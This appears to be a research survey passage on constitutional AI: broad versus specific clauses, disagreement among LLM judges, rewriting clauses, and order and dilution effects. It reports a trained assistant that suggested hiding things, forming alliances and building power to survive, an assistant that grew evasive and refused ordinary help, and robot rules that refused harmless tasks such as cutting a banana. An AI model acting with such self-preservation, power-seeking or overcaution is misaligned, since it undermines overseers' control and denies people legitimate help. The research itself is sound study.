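Crowdworkers who talked to the assistants found the mixed assistant as helpful as the standard one and nearly as harmless, even though its reward contained no labels aimed at ordinary harm. It was also much less likely to express worrying desires. When asked what it would do to protect something essential to its survival, the standard assistant typically suggested hiding the thing, making alliances and building up its own power. The mixed assistant said it would not do anything deceptive or harmful just to survive, because its role was to serve humanity.

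This comparison is less controlled than the one between preference models. Neither the clauses nor the questions used for the standard assistant's harmlessness labels targeted power-seeking, and the questions were designed to provoke toxic or illegal replies. The standard assistant's labels were also clamped probabilities, while the mixed assistant's were hard labels. The results show that a general constitution can be used to train a good assistant, but not how much of the difference between the assistants came from the clauses.

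The humanity-only assistant was about as harmless as the standard one after 250 steps, but then became evasive. It began many replies with "I am not designed to" and recommended asking a human instead. It received the least harmful automatic score of the three because the scoring did not penalise evasion. Crowdworkers, who were told to penalise evasion when both answers were harmless, eventually rated it worse.

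The general clauses did not prevent this, even though being useful is presumably part of what is best for humanity. The questions behind the labels all probed for worrying traits, so the judge had few chances to reward an answer for being useful. Adding human labels for helpfulness solved the problem. In this experiment, the general principle replaced a list of clauses about harm, but the rest of the training data was still needed.

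### What the drafter gives up

Training on the general clauses also made both humanity assistants neutral on nearly everything, including religion, politics and ethics. When asked whether they would say that society should welcome immigrants, both declined to express an opinion. Some developers would welcome this neutrality. None of the nine phrasings mentions political neutrality, but some favour an AI with no desires of its own, and training may perhaps have generalised this to having no opinions.

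Kundu and colleagues warn that generalisation from a broad principle can be unpredictable, and that a model which seems robustly harmless may still fail in unexpected ways. The approach also leaves the AI to interpret "good for humanity", which they call a potentially huge problem. Its interpretation depends in a complicated way on its training text and probably varies with language and era. They don't know whether the approach reduces discrimination or perpetuates it, and they suggest testing a version of the constitution that emphasises equal treatment.

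*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which compares AI constitutions with legal ones, describes the same drawback: a principle that applies more widely may be less transparent, because nobody can predict how a vague text will be applied. The problem gets worse if judges read the same broad clause differently.

A list of specific clauses lets people see and dispute more of the decisions, although the judge still has to decide what counts as a desire for power. A critic who thinks an AI should be allowed to describe itself as an individual can object to the identity clauses, whereas under the general constitution they would first have to discover that the judge's labels favored one side of that question.

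### Is a longer clause more specific?

Anthropic's 2023 post on Claude's constitution seems to contradict the finding that specific clauses give finer control. The company was pleased with its broad "Above all" clause, but reports that writing much longer and more specific clauses tended to damage or reduce "generalization and effectiveness". Outsiders can't check this claim because the post gives no figures and doesn't print the clauses that failed.

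The two findings are compatible because Anthropic was describing the effect of lengthening a single clause, whereas the trait clauses are specific but short. The clause about "a desire for power and control", for example, has 13 words, while the broad clause has 44 and names several particular faults. Both findings would make sense if judges in 2023 handled short clauses better than long ones, whether broad or specific.

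Broad and narrow clauses also have different measures of success. A clause can generalise badly and still give good control over its own subject, just as the trait model did best on the traits and worse on ordinary harm. A developer has reason to prefer the broad clause if the aim is good behaviour in unforeseen situations, and to add a narrow one after noticing a particular fault.

Anthropic has used both general and specific principles. Its 2023 list includes six of the nine humanity phrasings, almost word for word, alongside clauses about power, caution and personal identity. The long constitution of January 2026, as quoted in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), says that clear rules are predictable and easy to evaluate but "fail to anticipate every situation", while judgment "can adapt to novel situations". A long constitution can therefore still leave much to the judge's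 discretion.

### The one-line rule in a robot's prompt

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) compares the one-line rule with many longer constitutions. It tests which one best helps a model recognise instructions that a robot should refuse, such as leaving a kitchen unattended with the stove on.

The model receives a prompt containing a constitution, a description or image of a scene, and an instruction, and decides whether the instruction violates the constitution. Its verdict is correct if it forbids an instruction that people labelled undesirable or allows one they labelled acceptable. The experiment therefore measures the model's judgment when the constitution is in its prompt, which is closest to a compliance check. Nobody used the verdicts as training labels, and the model never had to choose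 between two answers.

The table shows accuracy on situations that the team generated from hospital injury reports.

| Constitution | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.7% | 90.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics | 87.6% | 92.0% |
| "Best for humanity", one line | 91.1% | 91.3% |
| Nine lines credited to Anthropic | 90.9% | 91.7% |
| 12 generated rules, amended ten times | 92.3% | 91.3% |
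| Six generated rules | 94.7% | 93.2% |

The one-line rule did about as well as the nine-line version. The best result came from six rules that a language model wrote from images of risky scenes, but the lead is small. The test set has only 163 human labels, so the 3.5-point gap between the one-line rule and the six rules on Gemini amounts to about six instructions. Both models date from 2024 or earlier, and they were already right about 90% of the time without a constitution, which left little room for one to help.

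Sermanet and colleagues therefore added a harder condition. They told the model that its common-sense understanding of good and bad was reversed, but that it still had to follow its constitution strictly. A model that relies on its own values should now get most verdicts wrong, while one that relies on the text should be largely unaffected. These are some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro on the full benchmark:

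| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal accuracy | Accuracy with values reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| "Best for humanity", amended twice | 185 | 85.9% | 68.5% |
| "Best for humanity", amended ten times | 384 | 86.2% | 65.4% |
| Nine lines credited to Anthropic | 559 | 86.4% | 69.8% |
| 128 rules generated from images | 12,520 | 85.6% | 63.4% |
| 128 rules generated from science fiction | 17,413 | 83.9% | 79.6% |
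| 128 image-based rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

Under normal conditions, the length of the constitution has little effect on the score. "Do no harm" scores 86.3%, and a text of nearly 300,000 characters scores 87.7%. Sermanet and colleagues note that the short text's high score may mostly reflect the model's own good judgment, since three words carry little information.

When they reversed the model's values, the differences became large. A rough calculation shows how much each text anchors the verdicts. Suppose the reversal flips some verdicts and leaves a share s unchanged, and that it affects right and wrong verdicts equally. If n is the normal accuracy, the reversed accuracy r is

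r = s × n + (1 − s) × (1 − n)

and therefore

s = (r − (1 − n)) ÷ (2n − 1)

For the one-line rule with two amendments, s is (0.685 − 0.141) ÷ 0.718, or about 76%. For the science-fiction rules, it is about 94%. By this estimate, the reversal changed about 24% of the verdicts under the short general rule and about 6% under the longer specific one. With no constitution, s is only 26%, but that model answered a different question, whether the instruction was undesirable.

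This quantifies the concern that a general clause leaves moral questions to the judge. A judge with bad values can still correctly apply a rule such as "Do not exit the fenced area", an example from Sermanet and colleagues, because the rule doesn't depend on an idea of goodness. "Do what's best for humanity" has almost no content apart from the judge's idea of what is good. The reversal is artificial, since a real judge would more likely have slightly mistaken values than inverted ones. But the same reasoning applies to smaller errors, so the more general the clause, the more of the judge's errors end up in the labels.

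Longer constitutions don't always give more of this protection. The 128 image-based rules had a reversed accuracy of 63.4%, lower than the one-line rule after two amendments, despite being almost 70 times as long. Many of the generated rules are quite vague, such as "I should avoid actions that could cause harm, distress, or confusion to humans." In each round of amendment, a language model invents a case that breaks the rule and revises the rule to cover it. Sermanet and colleagues say this tends to make rules more general as well as longer.

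The benchmark also favoured the generated rules. The image-based rules came from the same process that produced 789 of the benchmark's 1,140 human-labelled instructions, although the team kept the individual scenes separate. Rules written with certain situations in mind should do well in those situations, and "best for humanity" was not written that way. The injury reports are a fairer test, since none of the rules came from them.

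Specific rules can also be too restrictive. In a live demonstration, the model refused to let a user cut a banana because one of its rules protected fragile items. Another generated rule forbade touching door handles without adult supervision, which might suit a hospital but would make a household robot nearly useless. A judge working from a general principle would probably avoid both mistakes.

### Splitting broad criteria into narrow ones

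More recent evidence comes from rubrics. *RubricRAG* (2026) distinguishes three levels of detail in rubric criteria: five broad criteria such as accuracy and completeness, 37 narrower ones shared by many questions, and criteria written for a single question. A constitution can contain clauses like the first two kinds, but it can't anticipate every question.

*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) reports large gains from repeatedly splitting coarse criteria into finer ones that separate good answers from bad. Accuracy on JudgeBench, which tests whether judges pick the better of two answers, rose by up to 17.7 percentage points. When the finer rubrics supplied the reward, it rose by up to 160% for one small model and 60% for another, compared with roughly 10% to 20% for earlier rubric methods. The improvement carried over to two separate benchmarks.

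We can't credit all of these gains to detail, because the method also extends the rubric to qualities that the original criteria missed. A rubric is also usually written for one question, so every criterion in it is relevant. The trait clauses had the same advantage when each question came with a clause on its subject.

Clauses can also be unhelpfully narrow. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) examines methods that infer clauses that could explain existing preference labels. A simple version produced clauses such as "Select the response that includes more specific hashtags", which is irrelevant to most conversations. An improved version produced a clause that prefers actionable steps "unless the prompt explicitly requests general concepts or product recommendations". This condition makes the clause more precise and tells the judge when to ignore it, so the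 clause does less damage when it is paired with a prompt it doesn't suit.

How much detail a judge needs probably depends on its ability. Shan and Shao cite recent work suggesting that smaller judges may require more precise rubrics, while larger ones can work with coarser criteria. That would favour general clauses as judges improve, but only where the drafter is content with the judge's own standard of what is good. Greater ability does not help a judge infer its developers' particular views from a general clause, such as whether they agree with Parfit about identity.

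## Do different judges read a broad clause the same way?

Different judges often disagree about whether an answer satisfies a broad clause. Kundu et al. had a single judge label their data under "do what's best for humanity", so their results can't show whether another judge would have produced the same labels. He et al. gave five judges the same clauses and conversations. On 20 of the 56 clauses, the judges disagreed in more than half of the conversations. Telling the judges how to interpret a clause reduced the disagreement somewhat. Rewriting the clause nearly eliminated a different kind of disagreement, between simulated interpreters, but sometimes changed what the clause required.

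### Five models and 56 clauses

The judges were open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 27 to 70 billion parameters. Each judge checked real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, for compliance with one adapted Anthropic clause at a time. The team tested all 56 clauses on 1,000 conversations and the most disputed clauses on 5,000.

These are two of the most disputed clauses and two of the least disputed:

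| The response must | Conversations without a unanimous verdict |
|---|---|
| Clearly recognise a right to universal equality and fair treatment | 94% |
| "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit" | 86% |
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | 24% |
| Respect the right to freedom of thought, expression and religion | 21% |

If five judges tossed coins, they would not be unanimous in about 94% of conversations (1 − 2 × (1/2)⁵). The models did no better on the equality clause, but they weren't necessarily guessing. If two models labelled every conversation yes and three labelled every conversation no, they would never be unanimous, although each would be perfectly consistent.

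Many of the disagreements may be about whether a response complies with a clause when it says nothing about the clause's subject. Suppose a user asks for a spreadsheet formula and gets a correct one. A strict judge could say the answer doesn't "clearly recognise" a right to equality, while a lenient judge could pass it because nothing in it denies that right. The prompt had no option for "does not apply", and He and colleagues note that constitutional AI doesn't explicitly check whether a clause is relevant.

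Breadth alone can't explain the results, because the clause on freedom of thought is about as broad as the one on equality. "Respect" may be easier to satisfy by saying nothing. The 94% comes from compliance checks, so we can't use it to predict preference labels.

### Measuring disagreement with entropy

Counting unanimous verdicts treats a 4–1 split the same as a 3–2 split. He and colleagues therefore also use entropy, a measure of how evenly the verdicts are divided. If a share p of the judges says yes, the entropy is

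H = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

A term with a share of zero counts as zero. For five judges, this gives:

5–0 split: H = −1 × log₂(1) = 0

4–1 split: H = −0.8 × log₂(0.8) − 0.2 × log₂(0.2) = 0.72

3–2 split: H = −0.6 × log₂(0.6) − 0.4 × log₂(0.4) = 0.97

The maximum entropy is 1, for an even split, which five judges can't produce. The equality clause averaged 0.81. Given that average and some disagreement in 94% of the conversations, about 41% of all conversations must have split 4–1 and 53% must have split 3–2. Replacing one judge could reverse the majority verdict in the 3–2 cases.

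If every conversation had one correct verdict, either the majority or the minority would be wrong whenever the judges split. Their average error rate on the equality clause would therefore be at least 0.41 × 1/5 + 0.53 × 2/5, or about 29%. Entropy can't show which side is wrong.

### Do stronger judges agree on a longer document?

These judges were fairly small, and each clause was a single sentence, but stronger judges with a detailed document have also disagreed. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro OpenAI's full Model Spec, a long description of how its models should behave. The three judges classified 5,000 responses as compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of responses, and Fleiss' kappa for all three was only 0.42. The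 questions forced trade-offs between values, so agreement on ordinary conversations would probably be higher.

Claude was stricter on average, flagging 48.1% of responses as non-compliant or ambiguous, compared with 35.5% for o3. The two disagreed on 32.5% of responses, and Claude's strictness explains only part of that disagreement. If the 32.5% figure counts "non-compliant" and "ambiguous" as the same verdict, Claude alone flagged about 22.5% of all responses and o3 alone flagged about 10%.

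In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the response supplied one. The o3 model rated the response compliant because the science it included was accurate, while Claude rated it non-compliant because leaving out well-established theories sacrificed factual accuracy. In another case, o3 was stricter and faulted an explanation of how banks assess loans for lacking a disclaimer about financial advice. Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and concluded that most came from different readings of the document rather than from a judge overlooking something.

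### Broad and narrow readings

Lawyers have long argued about how to read a text that doesn't settle a case. Textualists rely on the ordinary meaning of the words, while purposivists ask what the text was meant to achieve. He et al. turned these positions into two sets of instructions for judges. Under the narrow instructions, the judge must apply the clause exactly as written, without guessing at its purpose, while under the broad ones it must serve that purpose, even if that means departing from the literal wording.

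To find each model's default leaning, the team selected conversations in which the two instructions produced opposite verdicts and checked which verdict the model gave without instructions. All five models leaned towards the broad reading on average. Broad readings dominated completely for the clauses on minimising existential risks and on supporting "life, liberty, and personal security". But most models leaned towards the narrow reading for the clause on being ethical and avoiding toxicity, racism and sexism, and for the one on not offending non-Western cultural traditions.

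A general reluctance to fail ordinary answers would also fit these four examples. The spreadsheet formula passes a clause about supporting life and liberty only if the judge reads the clause broadly, perhaps by counting any help to someone as support. But a ban on offensive content fails fewer answers if the judge reads it narrowly. The models may prefer whichever reading lets an innocuous answer pass. The published leanings don't show whether they do this or actually favor a clause's purpose over its wording.

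Leaving out the instructions does not make a judge neutral. He and colleagues illustrate this with a dialogue in which GPT-4 operates a lift under Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which forbid a robot to allow harm "through inaction". A couple wanted to go to the lobby during a lockdown for a deadly virus. GPT-4 kept the doors closed, even after being told that sixteen hours had passed and one passenger was crying. The laws include no rule for whether infection or imprisonment is the greater harm, so the model had to decide.

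### Telling judges how to interpret the clause

The first remedy He and colleagues tested was giving all five judges the same interpretive method. They tried the broad and narrow instructions and ten methods adapted from canons of construction, the conventions courts use to interpret legal texts. They tested these on the five clauses with the highest entropy across the panel.

| Clause | Entropy with no method | With the best method | With the worst method |
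|---|---|---|---|
| Universal equality | 0.81 | 0.55 (negative implication) | 0.79 (narrow) |
| Humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 (surplus meaning) | 0.71 (three methods tied) |
| Flexibility and human control | 0.64 | 0.43 (negative implication) | 0.67 (omitted case) |
| Few assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 (broad, harmonisation) | 0.55 (negative implication) |
| Caution | 0.56 | 0.42 (harmonisation) | 0.57 (consistent usage) |

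Under the negative implication rule, a judge treats anything a clause leaves out of a list as deliberately excluded. Under the surplus meaning rule, the judge assumes that every word adds something, and under harmonisation, the judge reads the parts of a clause as compatible. The omitted case rule is not to stretch a clause to situations it doesn't cover, and the consistent usage rule is to give a repeated term the same meaning throughout.

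Entropy fell in 55 of the 60 combinations of clause and method. The surplus meaning method had the lowest average entropy across the five clauses, at 0.52, compared with 0.67 without a method. No method was best for every clause. Negative implication, for example, was the most effective on two clauses and the least effective on another. Even with the best method, the equality clause remained more disputed than most of the 56 clauses were without any method.

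It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the methods themselves. The consistent usage method reduced entropy on the humanity clause from 0.76 to 0.67, even though no term in that clause repeats. Only the prompts with a method warned judges that many clauses contain ambiguities they must resolve. Adding this warning to the prompt without a method would show whether it caused part of the improvement.

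Restricting judges to fewer methods can increase entropy, although He and colleagues also argue that, in principle, it never should. If ten of twelve methods lead to yes and two lead to no, the entropy is 0.65. Keeping only one method from each side raises it to 1. Imposing a single method would bring the entropy to zero if every judge applied it identically, but the table shows that these judges did not.

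### Rewriting the clause until interpreters agree

The second remedy changes the clause rather than the judge. He and colleagues had one model, Qwen2.5-32B, apply each clause under all twelve methods to simulate twelve interpreters. They selected the five clauses on which these interpreters disagreed most. A smaller model then rewrote those clauses in one of two ways.

With the prompting approach, the rewriter saw three conversations that had divided the interpreters and proposed ten new versions of the clause. The team kept the version with the lowest average entropy and repeated the process for up to ten rounds, stopping when the improvement fell below 0.01. The other approach trained the rewriter by reinforcement learning, with the reward

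reward = 0.8 × (1 − average entropy) + 0.2 × similarity to the original text

The similarity term discouraged large edits. The best rewrites came from a rewriter trained on all five clauses, and the team tested them on 5,000 new conversations:

| Original requirement | Rewritten requirement | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty | "not promote or condone" them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
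| "respect" everyone's privacy, reputation and property | "not infringe upon" them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| "respect" freedom of thought, expression and religion | Contain nothing that "violates" the right to them | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| "minimize overall threats to humanity" | "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity" | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| "minimize long-term risks for humanity" | "prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks to humanity" | 0.337 | 0.016 |

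When one of twelve interpreters disagrees with the rest, the entropy is about 0.41. The clause on overall threats therefore went from the equivalent of one dissenter in every conversation to one dissenter in about 8% of conversations.

These results give little evidence about whether different models would agree on the new wording, because He and colleagues did not test the rewritten clauses on the five-model panel. Disagreement between models can differ sharply from disagreement within one model. The equality clause divided the five models more than any other, yet Qwen2.5-32B gave almost the same verdicts on it under all twelve methods, with an entropy of at most 0.03. There would have been almost nothing for the rewriting procedure to fix. Conversely, the team's five clauses for rewriting included those on torture and freedom of thought, although different models already agreed on these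 more than on most others.

### Agreement is not correctness

Interpreters can agree perfectly on a rewritten clause even if it misses the rule-maker's intent. He and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes verdicts more consistent but doesn't guarantee that they match that intent. The clearest failure came from the prompting approach, which turned the clause on long-term risks into a demand for "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". Interpreters can easily agree on whether an answer contains a song, but a song has almost nothing to do with long-term risks.

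To catch such changes, the team asked seven people whether each rewrite substantially changed the meaning. A majority approved all five rewrites in the table, but only one of the five produced by prompting. This check only compares two texts, so it doesn't test whether the new clause leads to the verdicts the original authors would give.

The check can miss changes in a clause's meaning and in its influence on training, as it did with the torture clause. The original requires answers to oppose torture and slavery, while the rewrite only forbids promoting or condoning them. A neutral summary of how Roman slave markets worked passes the new version but arguably fails the old one. The rewrite probably increased agreement partly because most answers never mention torture or slavery and so pass automatically. This reduces the clause's influence on training, because a clause can't teach a model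 to prefer one answer over another when both pass.

Suppose the people who wrote a clause would fail 100 of 1,000 answers, but all twelve interpreters pass every answer under the new wording. Entropy is zero and the verdicts match the writers' on 90% of answers, yet the interpreters miss every answer the clause was meant to catch. A better test would have the writers judge a sample of conversations before anyone rewrites the clause, then compare the new verdicts with theirs.

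Zhang and colleagues found a related problem with unanimous verdicts. When a user asked how to build self-defence tools, all the OpenAI models tested refused to explain how to make a firearm from household items. Some suggested safe alternatives and others only refused, but the compliance check passed them all because the specification was not detailed enough to distinguish the more helpful refusals.

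A later system from the same research group is designed to preserve intent more directly. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite a whole list of 57 clauses based on OpenAI's Model Spec while also searching for conversations that the new list left ambiguous. A written rubric penalises departures from the original intent, which should work better than measuring changes in the text because adding the word "not" can reverse a clause. The two best lists both gained clauses that set priorities and exemptions. Liao and colleagues still say that people should check every rewritten list, and they note that the Model Spec has no set of correct verdicts to test against.

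### Rules, standards and deliberate vagueness

He and his colleagues don't want to remove all ambiguity, because vague wording can help people agree on a text when they would disagree about its details, and it leaves room for situations nobody foresaw. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* makes a similar point by citing the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who argued that lawmakers don't know what facts will arise and haven't fully decided what they want in cases they have never considered.

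Legal theorists call this a choice between rules and standards. A rule specifies the conditions for compliance, while a standard requires judgment. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) gives a speed limit of 45 miles per hour as an example of a rule. The duty to take reasonable care is a standard, so a court may have to decide how long a grocery store can reasonably take to clean up a spill. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) places rules and standards at opposite ends of a continuum. Rules limit discretion and make decisions more consistent, but they can cover too much or too little. Standards suit cases where individual circumstances matter.

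By this distinction, "Your response must not include personal, private, or confidential information belonging to others" is fairly close to a rule, and "demonstrate caution and conservative judgment" is a standard. Rewriting a clause to reduce disagreement usually makes it more like a rule. He and colleagues observe that narrow prohibitions tended to be stable under the twelve methods. Entropy was about 0.04 for the bans on threats and on medical advice, compared with 0.54 for the clause on minimising existential risks. There were exceptions, such as the broad clause on being ethical and moral, which was as stable as the two bans.

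Courts can work with broad standards because higher courts can correct a judge's reading, precedents bind later decisions, and records of the legislative debate show what the drafters had in mind. He and colleagues argue that constitutional AI has no comparable safeguards, which makes vagueness riskier there. A drafter can supply a simple form of precedent by attaching decided examples to a clause. Zhang and colleagues suggest using disagreements between judges to find where examples are needed. Such examples increased agreement between judges on Han and Kim's negated criteria. For the equality clause, an example could settle whether an answer about spreadsheets has to mention equality.

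## Do the order and number of clauses change the verdict?

When a judge rates an answer on several criteria at once, the order of the criteria affects the ratings. In tests on six open models, a criterion's average score differed by 0.2 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale between its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring positions in the list. The effect of list length is less certain. Verdicts on one criterion often change when others are added to the prompt, but no published study appears to have measured how much influence a constitution clause loses as the list grows. If trainers draw one clause at random for each comparison, the judge sees only that clause, so order has no effect.

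### The order of scores and the order of criteria

A rating prompt can contain a list of possible scores, perhaps from "1: reveals a great deal of private information" to "5: reveals none", and a list of criteria, such as privacy, honesty and helpfulness. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* tested the order of each list separately, on judges with 9 to 120 billion parameters.

To test the order of the scores, the researchers used 640 chatbot answers, 96 stories and 400 news summaries. They showed the judge the scale for each item in ten orders, with every score appearing twice in every position. A judge with no position bias would choose each position 20% of the time. To test the order of the criteria, they kept the scale fixed and rotated the list of criteria, which had six for stories and four for summaries. The judge gave all its ratings in one reply, without explanations.

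The table shows the results for news summaries. The last two columns give the gap between a criterion's average scores in its best and worst positions.

| Judge | Chose first score listed | Chose last score listed | Average gap across criteria | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.9% | 23.7% | 0.53 | 0.80 |
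| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.6% | 24.3% | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% | 0.43 | 0.61 |

GPT-OSS-120B had almost no preference for a position on the scale, but its ratings still moved by 0.30 points on average when the criteria changed places. Across both datasets, a criterion's position had a statistically significant effect on its rating in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. For example, Qwen3.5-9B's ratings for story engagement were 0.52 points above their usual average when that criterion came first and 0.25 points below when it came fourth. Because the judge writes its ratings in list order, the experiment can't separate the effect of a criterion's position from the effect of how many ratings the judge has already given.

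The order of the options also matters for compliance checks that list the permitted verdicts. On a scale with only two scores, the two Gemma models had a bias equivalent to choosing one position just under 59% of the time instead of 50%. Telling judges to ignore the order barely helped, but adding a worked reference point for each end of the scale reduced the bias by about a third.

### Averaging over several orders

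Suppose a judge adds 0.5 points to whichever criterion comes first and subtracts 0.5 from whichever comes third. Without this bias, its average scores for a set of answers would be 3.0 for privacy, 3.4 for honesty and 3.2 for helpfulness.

| Order of the criteria | Privacy | Honesty | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy, honesty, helpfulness | 3.5 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| Honesty, helpfulness, privacy | 2.5 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
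| Helpfulness, privacy, honesty | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| Average | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.2 |

In the original order, privacy gets the highest score even though it should get the lowest. Averaging over the three rotations recovers the correct scores, because each criterion appears once in each position.

Averaging over randomly shuffled orders reduces the bias but doesn't cancel it exactly. In this example, a single random order gives a typical error of about 0.41 points. Averaging over K orders divides that by the square root of K, so the error is 0.24 with three orders, 0.18 with five and 0.13 with ten. Three orders give about 62% of the reduction that ten give, and five give about 81%.

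The measured results for the order of scores are similar. For judges that benefited from averaging across orders, using three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement in correlation with human ratings that ten gave, and using five gave about 85%. Balanced orders were rarely better than random ones. Repeating a single order ten times gave only 8% of the improvement, because a judge at temperature 0 produces mostly the same output each time.

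Averaging over eight or twelve orders of the criteria significantly improved the correlation with human ratings in six of twelve combinations of judge and dataset, with the largest improvement from 0.20 to 0.29. The researchers didn't test three or five orders, so averaging over three to five orders for a list of clauses is only a reasonable guess.

Some of the improvement may come from finer scores rather than less bias, because averaging turns whole-number ratings into fractions. When the team made Qwen3.5-9B's output more random and averaged its ratings, the correlation on stories rose from 0.22 to 0.31 although the position bias stayed the same. Averaging over score orders also changed which of four answers ranked first on 15% to 41% of prompts. Some of those changes may have occurred because whole-number ratings on a five-point scale often tie, and averaging breaks the ties.

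Judging every comparison in three orders triples the number of calls. Shuffling the clauses for each comparison, as with the order of the answers, avoids the extra calls. Exceptions should stay attached to their rules, since moving an exception to the front disrupted many verdicts in the policy test. If some clauses are meant to take priority, that has to be written explicitly in the constitution.

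### Measuring how clauses dilute each other

Dilution is the fall in one clause's influence on verdicts as a drafter adds others. One can measure the influence by removing the clause and counting how many verdicts change:

influence = verdicts changed by removing the clause − verdicts changed by removing an irrelevant one

Removing a clause also shortens the prompt and moves later clauses up, so subtracting rerun noise alone isn't enough to isolate the clause's effect. Removing an irrelevant clause, such as one about recipe formatting, from the same place causes the same changes.

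A test of a privacy clause could work like this:

1. Collect pairs of answers that differ in how well they protect privacy.
2. Have the judge compare them under a list of five clauses that includes the privacy clause.
3. Remove the privacy clause, judge the same pairs again and count the changed verdicts.
4. Put an irrelevant clause in the same place, judge the pairs once more and count how many verdicts differ from those in step 3.
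5. Repeat with 15 and 50 clauses, using several random selections of the other clauses and several positions for the privacy clause.

With 1,000 pairs, the results might look like this:

| Clauses in the list | Changed by removing the privacy clause | Changed by removing an irrelevant clause | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 5% | 12 points |
| 15 | 9% | 5% | 4 points |
| 50 | 6% | 5% | 1 point |

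Treating the two counts as independent samples gives a standard error of about 1 point in the last row, so the clause might have no influence in the longest list. Using about 4,000 pairs would halve the standard error.

A drafter should expect some dilution even from a perfectly attentive judge. Suppose each clause has one vote and is equally likely to favour either answer. In a list with an odd number of clauses, n, the chance that the others split evenly and leave the decision to the privacy clause is

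C(n − 1, (n − 1) ÷ 2) ÷ 2^(n − 1)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Removing the clause then leaves a tie, and breaking ties at random changes half of those verdicts. This works out at about 19% of all verdicts with 5 clauses, 10% with 15 and 6% with 51. A much steeper fall would suggest that the judge was overlooking the clause in longer lists. Real clauses are not independent, so this is only a rough benchmark.

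When one clause is drawn at random for each label, a clause's share of the labels shrinks as the list grows, from 20% in a list of five to 2% in a list of 50. Kyrychenko and colleagues compared constitutions of 58 and 15 clauses, but we can't learn from this comparison how a judge handles a long list, because each label came from a single clause.

### Judging criteria together or one at a time

The closest evidence on dilution comes from judges that check an answer against several criteria. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) had four open models check replies in medical conversations against lists of criteria. Each model judged every criterion alone and then as part of a group, where each criterion still got its own verdict. The table shows how often a criterion's verdict in a group differed from its verdict alone. The last column shows how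 often verdicts changed when the full list, capped at ten criteria, was reordered with nothing else changed.

| Judge | Group of 2 | Group of 4 | Group of 8 | New order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 12.9% | 15.6% | 15.7% | 11.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 9.9% | 11.0% | 12.6% | 11.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 10.5% | 11.8% | 11.6% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.3% | 25.1% | 26.7% | 21.7% |

Rerun noise was at most 2%, so most of these changes are real effects of the prompt. Most of the change came from adding a second criterion, and going from four criteria to eight added at most 1.6 points. Reordering the list changed nearly as many verdicts as judging the criteria together did. The verdicts therefore seem sensitive to the surrounding text in general, more than to crowding in long lists. The number of criteria had more effect when the judges scored answers to scientific questions from 0 to 4. Qwen3-32B's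 scores on these answers differed 16.3% of the time in groups of two criteria and 24.0% in groups of eight.

The researchers emphasise a more dramatic result, that even Qwen3-32B gave matching verdicts on every criterion in only 36% of the medical conversations. A longer list has more chances for at least one mismatch, so this measure falls with length even if each verdict is equally stable. If each of eight verdicts has an 11.6% chance of changing, the probability that all eight stay the same is 0.884⁸, or 37%, which is close to the 35% observed for groups of eight.

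Changed verdicts aren't necessarily worse. The team compared the medical verdicts with those of GPT-4.1, a stronger judge. Qwen3-8B agreed with GPT-4.1 on 73% of criteria when judging them separately and 77% when judging them together, while Qwen3-32B's agreement fell from 83.0% to 81.5%. In one example from a different dataset, a judge gave an answer about business ethics 3 for both comprehension and factual support when scoring them separately, but 4 for comprehension and 2 for factual support when scoring them together.

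The same study trained judges to reason about a criterion in a group as they did when judging it alone. Qwen3-8B's exact agreement on the scientific questions rose from 77% to 91%. The training did not help Qwen3-32B on the medical conversations. It also treats the separate verdict as correct, though that verdict may sometimes be wrong.

For preference labels, the main risk is that a judge starts to favour the same answer on every criterion. *Multi-Crit* (2025) had multimodal models choose between two answers under several criteria. Judging all the criteria in one pass affected some models more than others, and GPT-4o's performance clearly dropped. The paper attributes the drop to dependence between the verdicts, which makes a judge more likely to prefer the same answer throughout. If answer A is better on four criteria but reveals someone's address, a judge could wrongly prefer it on privacy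 too, and the privacy criterion would then lose its influence on the label.

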